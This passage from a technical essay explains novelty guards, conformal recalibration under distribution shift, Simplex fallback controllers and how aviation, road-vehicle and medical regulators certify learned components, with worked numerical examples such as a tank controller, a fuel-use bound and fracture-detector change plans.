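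They also show that a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs solves the problem. If every unfamiliar claim is more than $5 from every familiar one, the guard can accept any claim within $5 of a recorded amount without ever admitting an unfamiliar one. It may refuse familiar claims, but this becomes rarer as the record grows. If the $100 range is divided into 20 bands of $5, a familiar claim can be refused only when its band contains no recorded claim. With 740 independent records, the probability of that is at most 1% on average, whatever the distribution of claims. Without a limit on the range, the method still works with enough examples, but the number needed can't be known in advance.

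Familiar data can't show that the $5 gap exists, so an engineer has to assume it. The gap also depends on how the guard measures distance. AUTO's guard compared wording, which doesn't clearly separate fraud tickets from billing tickets, even though their meanings clearly differ. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well partly because their test datasets have convenient properties such as a clear gap.

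A small, fixed vocabulary makes the problem easier. If familiar and unfamiliar records never coincide, a guard can accept only exact matches to records already collected, and the collection will eventually include every familiar record. With a hundred million possible records, this may take too long to be practical. Fang and colleagues conclude that no detector will work everywhere and that different settings need different detectors.

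### Recalibrating after a shift

An operator who knows how the mix of inputs has changed can correct the threshold. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extends the guarantee to this case by weighting each calibration example. The weight is the likelihood of that input now divided by its likelihood at calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a medical system calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults, then used on 5% infants and 95% adults. Each infant gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 and each adult gets 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, so an adult counts 19 times as much as an infant in choosing the threshold.

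When the data changes gradually, the limit on a guard's false refusal rate rises from α to α plus twice the average distance between the old examples and the new input, measured by the total variation distance from the previous section. With α = 10% and an average distance of 5%, the limit rises to 20%. The distances are never known exactly, so in practice people give recent examples more weight and choose the weights by judgment.

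AUTO records new answers only for inputs its guard has refused, so the guard's past decisions determine which data are used to set its next threshold. Ordinary weighting assumes that the new distribution does not depend on the calibration data, which does not hold here. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory to feedback over several rounds, but the operator still has to know enough about the process to calculate the weights.

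Recalibrating on recent inputs without labels is risky. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit on what any such method can achieve. Suppose the target false-refusal rate α is 10%, and 280 of the next 1,000 inputs score above the old threshold. Those 280 might be 80 familiar inputs and 200 unfamiliar ones, or all 1,000 inputs might be familiar, with scores that have drifted upwards. The scores can look the same in both cases. To keep false refusals at 10% in the second case, the guard can refuse only 100 of the 280. Since it can't tell the cases apart, it would refuse only 100 in the first case too, and so catch only about 36% of the unfamiliar inputs. The old threshold would have caught all of them.

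### Handing control to a simpler controller

Control engineers have a well-developed design for fallback, called the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test complex new controllers safely on critical systems. A complex controller, which doesn't have to be proven safe, normally runs the system. A decision module switches between it and a simple controller that has been proven safe, which may do no more than stop the machine.

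The hard part is switching to the simple controller early enough. Suppose a learned controller fills the 100-litre tank from earlier sections, adding at most 20 litres a minute. The simple controller only closes the valve, which takes a minute, so up to 20 more litres can flow in after the switch. It can prevent an overflow if it takes over at 80 litres or less. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on.

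If the decision module checks the level once a minute, it can't wait until the level passes 80 to switch. The learned controller could take the tank from 80 to 100 before the next check, and the tank would then overflow while the valve closed. The module must therefore switch as soon as it measures a level above 60. This follows the usual method of shrinking the set of recoverable states by the furthest the system can move between checks.

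A module can be less cautious if it predicts the effect of each proposed action, as the synthesised shields described earlier do. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies this to autonomous vehicles by calculating every position the vehicle could reach within a short time. It assumes that an opposing vehicle keeps its speed and direction, so the prediction may be wrong if that vehicle swerves.

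A safe handover depends on a proof of the simple controller's behaviour over a stated range of conditions, correct readings of the current state, and a switch that acts before the system leaves the recoverable set. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that this design moves the burden of verification from the complex controller to the simple controller, the monitor and the switching logic. A novelty guard can't replace that monitor, because a familiar state can still be dangerous. For example, the guard may classify a tank level of 79 litres as familiar even though adding more than one litre would make recovery impossible.

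The system also needs a condition for returning control to the learned controller. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note that in the traditional design, the simple controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. Their system can hand control back to the neural controller and retrain it after it has proposed an unsafe action. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lets the decision module switch back once the system is safe and stable. For the tank, the module might wait until the level is below 40 litres, since returning control at 60 litres could make the two controllers alternate every few minutes.

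The same reasoning applies to software agents. For the mail agent, holding a message for review is like closing the valve, and is usually safe unless the message is urgent. But stopping an agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both unusable. In that case, the guard should decide whether to allow the move before the first change, or the operator should have a tested way to undo the changes already made.

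### When the fallback is another learned model

AUTO reverses the roles in Simplex. A simple, checked program handles ordinary cases, and an LLM with no proven properties handles unusual ones. The least predictable component therefore receives the hardest inputs. An LLM may still be the better choice because it can often handle situations that a fixed program can't, but using it as the fallback doesn't guarantee safety.

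*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use an unverified backup controller in a physical system. The design checks the backup controller's plans while the system runs, so the controller doesn't have to be proved safe in advance. Before a robot takes the main controller's next step, for example, the backup controller proposes a full plan that begins with that step and ends with the robot safely stopped. If the plan passes the check, the robot takes the step and stores the rest of the plan. If it fails, the robot follows the plan it stored earlier. The robot therefore always has a checked way to stop, even if both controllers are neural networks that sometimes make mistakes. The proof of this requires the first plan to be safe and depends on the model used to check the plans. Mehmood and colleagues used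 this approach to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft.

An LLM agent can work under similar checks when someone can state the limit precisely. For example, if no confidential file may leave the firm without approval, the gate should test every outgoing message, whether it came from a rule or the fallback. If the fallback's message fails the test, the last resort can simply be to hold it. The verified limit then still applies on unfamiliar inputs, provided the gate receives a correct record of the message.

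No such test exists for whether a ticket is really about fraud. The original agent was a consistent fallback for AUTO, but it repeated the mistakes it had already passed to the compiled programs, and the loop then recorded its answers as evidence for new programs. Correcting those mistakes takes information from outside the loop, such as a customer's later complaint or a decision by someone who knows all six categories. People can supply it only if the guard sends them a manageable number of cases. At 10,000 tickets a day, a guard with α = 0.4 could send them up to 4,000 familiar tickets, mixed in with any fraud cases it caught.

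## How regulated industries certify learned components

An aircraft manufacturer has to justify a learned component before passengers depend on it, whereas the developers of a ticket sorter can let a few hundred tickets through and count the mistakes afterwards. The manufacturer usually can't prove that the component will be right on inputs nobody has recorded, so regulators and standards bodies accept a combination of weaker evidence. The manufacturer limits the conditions of use, shows that its data covers them, tests a fixed version and monitors it in service. It also starts with tasks where a mistake does little harm.

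### From tracing code to assuring learning

To certify ordinary flight software, engineers write down what it must do, link each requirement to lines of code, and run tests until they have exercised all the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this fails for neural networks. Nobody can link a requirement to particular weights, and every input exercises all the units to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

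The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach to certifying learned components *learning assurance*. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA defines this as the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the component meets its requirements, and that it generalises and withstands disturbances well enough. How much confidence is adequate depends on how serious a failure could be. Aviation authorities grade components from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA will initially limit components trained on labelled examples to level C or below, and those trained without labels to level D.

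### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a component should work as intended. EASA starts with the conditions for the whole system, such as weather and location, and refines them for the learned component. For a camera that looks for a runway, the refined list might include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The component's range can be narrower than the system's, for example if the network performs badly in heavy rain. Occasionally it can be wider, if data from the wider range improves performance.

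The limits can also depend on each other. A heavily loaded airliner can't reach its highest cruising altitude, so separate ranges for weight and altitude would include combinations that never occur. EASA wants developers to identify such impossible cases, along with rare but possible ones.

Specialists then review the list and judge whether it is correct and complete. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, points out that developers receive no further guidance on how to define the domain.

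### Showing that the data covers the domain

With such a list, engineers can partly answer the question about generalisation by counting how much data they have for each combination of parameter ranges. For example, four parameters with five ranges each give 5⁴ = 625 combinations. As calculated earlier, 299 independent tests without an error support an error rate of at most 1%, so testing every combination to that standard takes 625 × 299 = 186,875 tests. If the error rate is at most 1% in every combination, the overall rate is also at most 1%, however often each combination occurs in service.

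With ten parameters there are almost ten million combinations, and the same standard requires about 2.9 billion tests. A narrow domain is therefore much easier to certify. Checking each parameter separately takes far less data but can miss gaps. For example, a dataset might include images of low sun and images of wet runways, but none that show them together.

EASA also asks developers to set requirements for the data, including its accuracy, labels and a record of where it came from. Developers need separate datasets for training, choosing between versions and final testing, though EASA may tolerate some overlap in less critical applications. Synthetic data can fill gaps, but the evidence then depends on the simulator. Removing an outlier while cleaning the data may remove the only example of a rare condition.

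### Freezing, verifying and monitoring the model

EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also plans to start with such models. A model that has stopped learning can still change when engineers convert it to run on an aircraft's computer, so they have to show that the conversion doesn't degrade its behaviour. If the hardware changes later, they have to analyse which evidence is still valid.

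Verification starts with measuring the model's performance on the independent test data. Engineers also examine how the model handles small disturbances and inputs near the edge of the domain, which Collins Aerospace (2023), an avionics manufacturer, compares to the abnormal inputs used in ordinary software tests. One EASA objective requires a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform on new data. This is hard to meet with theory alone, because PAC bounds like the one described earlier are usually too loose to be useful for large neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine theory with extensive tests. EASA also managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways to meet the learning-assurance objectives.

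In service, monitors check whether inputs leave the domain and whether performance falls. Engineers also search recorded data for drift, which is distribution shift over time. In the applications EASA's 2024 paper covers, a person can always override the system.

### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

Collins used a small neural network for its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins chose this function because a mistake would do little harm. The function is a level D component, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

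Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process, along with the results of tests against the function's requirements. The two then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA approved a document recording the agreement. The FAA thereby approved a method for showing compliance, which is a step short of approving a finished product. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, do not report the network's error rate.

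The function is also an unusually favourable case because the old algorithm can in principle give the right answer for any input. Engineers can fill a gap in the data by running the algorithm again. The ACAS Xu networks had a similar advantage because they imitated a lookup table. A network that recognises runways has no such reference, so people or other instruments have to establish the right answer for each image.

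The FAA and EASA put different weight on the development process. The FAA wants evidence about the finished model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of the data. It worries that the planned industry standard focuses too much on how developers built the model. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes a Collins speaker who also favours judging a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety. But an authority needs process records as well, because they can expose faults that make test results misleading, such as test images that were also in the training set.

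### What formal proof adds

EASA and Collins examined formal methods in a joint project, ForMuLA, and reported their findings in April 2023. Their test case was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, for maintenance staff on the ground. They showed that formal methods can help check a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and that statistical techniques can help assess data quality. They also concluded that the tools need to handle larger networks.

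If a network predicts a bearing's life from its vibration, an engineer might try to prove that stronger vibration never increases the predicted life. The engineer would still need to test the network's accuracy, because a network that predicted the same life for every bearing would also have this property.

Proof can also help limit the error between recorded examples. In Clavière, in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Collins presents a formal alternative to the usual statistical bounds. Any such bound requires some knowledge of the right answers between the examples. Suppose a network f estimates an aircraft's fuel use, y is the correct figure, and every input x in the domain is close to some recorded example x₀. Then

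|f(x) − y(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x₀)| + |f(x₀) − y(x₀)| + |y(x₀) − y(x)|.

Suppose every input in the domain lies within a set distance of a recorded example. If a verifier proves that the network's answer changes by at most 15 kg over that distance, tests show an error of at most 20 kg at every recorded example, and physics limits the change in the correct figure to 25 kg, the error is at most 60 kg throughout the domain. The 15 kg limit is proved, the 20 kg limit is measured, and the 25 kg limit is an assumption about the aircraft. The 60 kg bound does not apply to an input farther than the set distance from every example.

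### The aviation documents in late 2026

None of the new European documents is binding yet. EASA (2026) dates its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, to 10 November 2025. EASA proposed them in response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

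The third issue of the concept paper is also still a proposal. EASA (2026) published it in June and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, more autonomous systems and symbolic AI, which includes explicit rules. The second issue noted that some applicants were moving towards knowledge-based methods because of aviation's safety standards. An extracted rule runs as ordinary software, so existing standards can apply to it, but they depend on someone first stating what the software should do.

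SAE International calls the industry standard ARP6983, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, calls it ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, although EUROCAE's *WG-114* gave the end of 2026 as the target. Kirov's 2026 conference talk, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, still described the standard as under development. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

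Until the rules are final, EASA can set conditions for individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to give its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* named runway-overrun warnings as a likely first use. EASA's September 2026 paper lists guidance and research but no approved product.

### Safety cases for road vehicles

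In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, which deals with safety risks from AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a document ISO can issue before a full standard is ready. It complements older standards on faulty electronics and on systems that work as designed but can't cope with a situation.

Manufacturers present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. UL 4600, a 2020 standard for autonomous products, takes this approach.

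Suppose a delivery vehicle may drive only on dry streets in daylight, at up to 30 km/h. A pedestrian becomes visible at 40 metres, but the network misses them for two seconds. The vehicle covers about 17 metres in that time. If it then takes one second to react and slows by 5 metres per second every second, it needs another 15 metres to stop, which leaves about 8 metres between it and the pedestrian. At 50 km/h, the same sequence would take 61 metres.

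The safety case therefore allows for some mistakes by the network, provided that the speed limit holds and misses rarely last longer than two seconds. The stopping distance can be calculated, but the claim about misses needs statistical evidence from the same streets and conditions. The format lets an assessor see which claims fail if one assumption is wrong, but it does not help with a hazard that nobody included, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 10 metres away.

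### Planned changes in medical devices

A frozen model can't learn from new data, which is a particular problem in medicine because hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their effects on benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress provided the legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled software in December 2024.

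For example, a plan for software that detects fractures might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version finds at least 95% of fractures in a test set. The FDA would approve this test before anyone knew the result. If the test set contains 200 fractures, a version with a true detection rate of 93% has about a 17% chance of passing. If the manufacturer tries five such versions, each on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is about 60%. A good plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a larger margin.

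The three fields differ as follows.

| | Aviation | Road vehicles | Medicine (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the component change after approval? | The model is frozen, and changes need new evidence | Yes, but the manufacturer has to revise the safety case | Yes, within an authorised plan; other significant changes need a new application |
| What defines the permitted inputs? | An operational design domain with ranges for each parameter | An operational design domain, often covering roads, weather and speed | The intended use, including the patients and compatible equipment |
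| What role does formal proof have? | One possible way to meet some objectives | Possible evidence for individual claims | No set role; evidence comes mainly from performance tests |

### A variable nobody listed

Test data can fully cover every listed parameter and still miss a condition that affects the error rate. Suppose the list for the runway camera includes visibility, brightness and the angle of the sun, but not standing water. The network misplaces the runway in 0.1% of images when the runway is dry and 20% when it is wet. If 1% of the test images show a wet runway, the measured error rate is about 0.3%. At an airport where the runway is wet 30% of the time, the error rate is about 6.1%.

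In symbols, let z be the listed parameters and u the unlisted condition. The error rate for a given z is

error(z) = Σᵤ P(u | z) × error(z, u).

Testing every value of z measures this rate for the mixture of wet and dry runways in the test data. Applying the result elsewhere assumes that P(u | z) stays the same, and a monitor that checks only z can't detect a change in P(u | z).

The fuel estimate can fail in the same way. If ice on the wings increases fuel use but is not an input, two flights can have identical inputs and different correct fuel figures, so the assumed 25 kg limit on how fast the correct figure changes no longer holds.

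The remaining protection has to come from outside the list. A novelty detector that examines the whole image may react to the reflections, or a comparison with satellite navigation may show that the model has put the runway in the wrong place. EASA expects applicants to reduce the risk that remains when they can't fully explain or verify a model, and its limits on criticality restrict the damage. Once engineers identify standing water as the cause, they can add it to the domain and collect the missing images. An aircraft manufacturer would then need approval for the retrained model. A medical manufacturer with a similar problem could avoid a new application only if its plan already described that kind of change.
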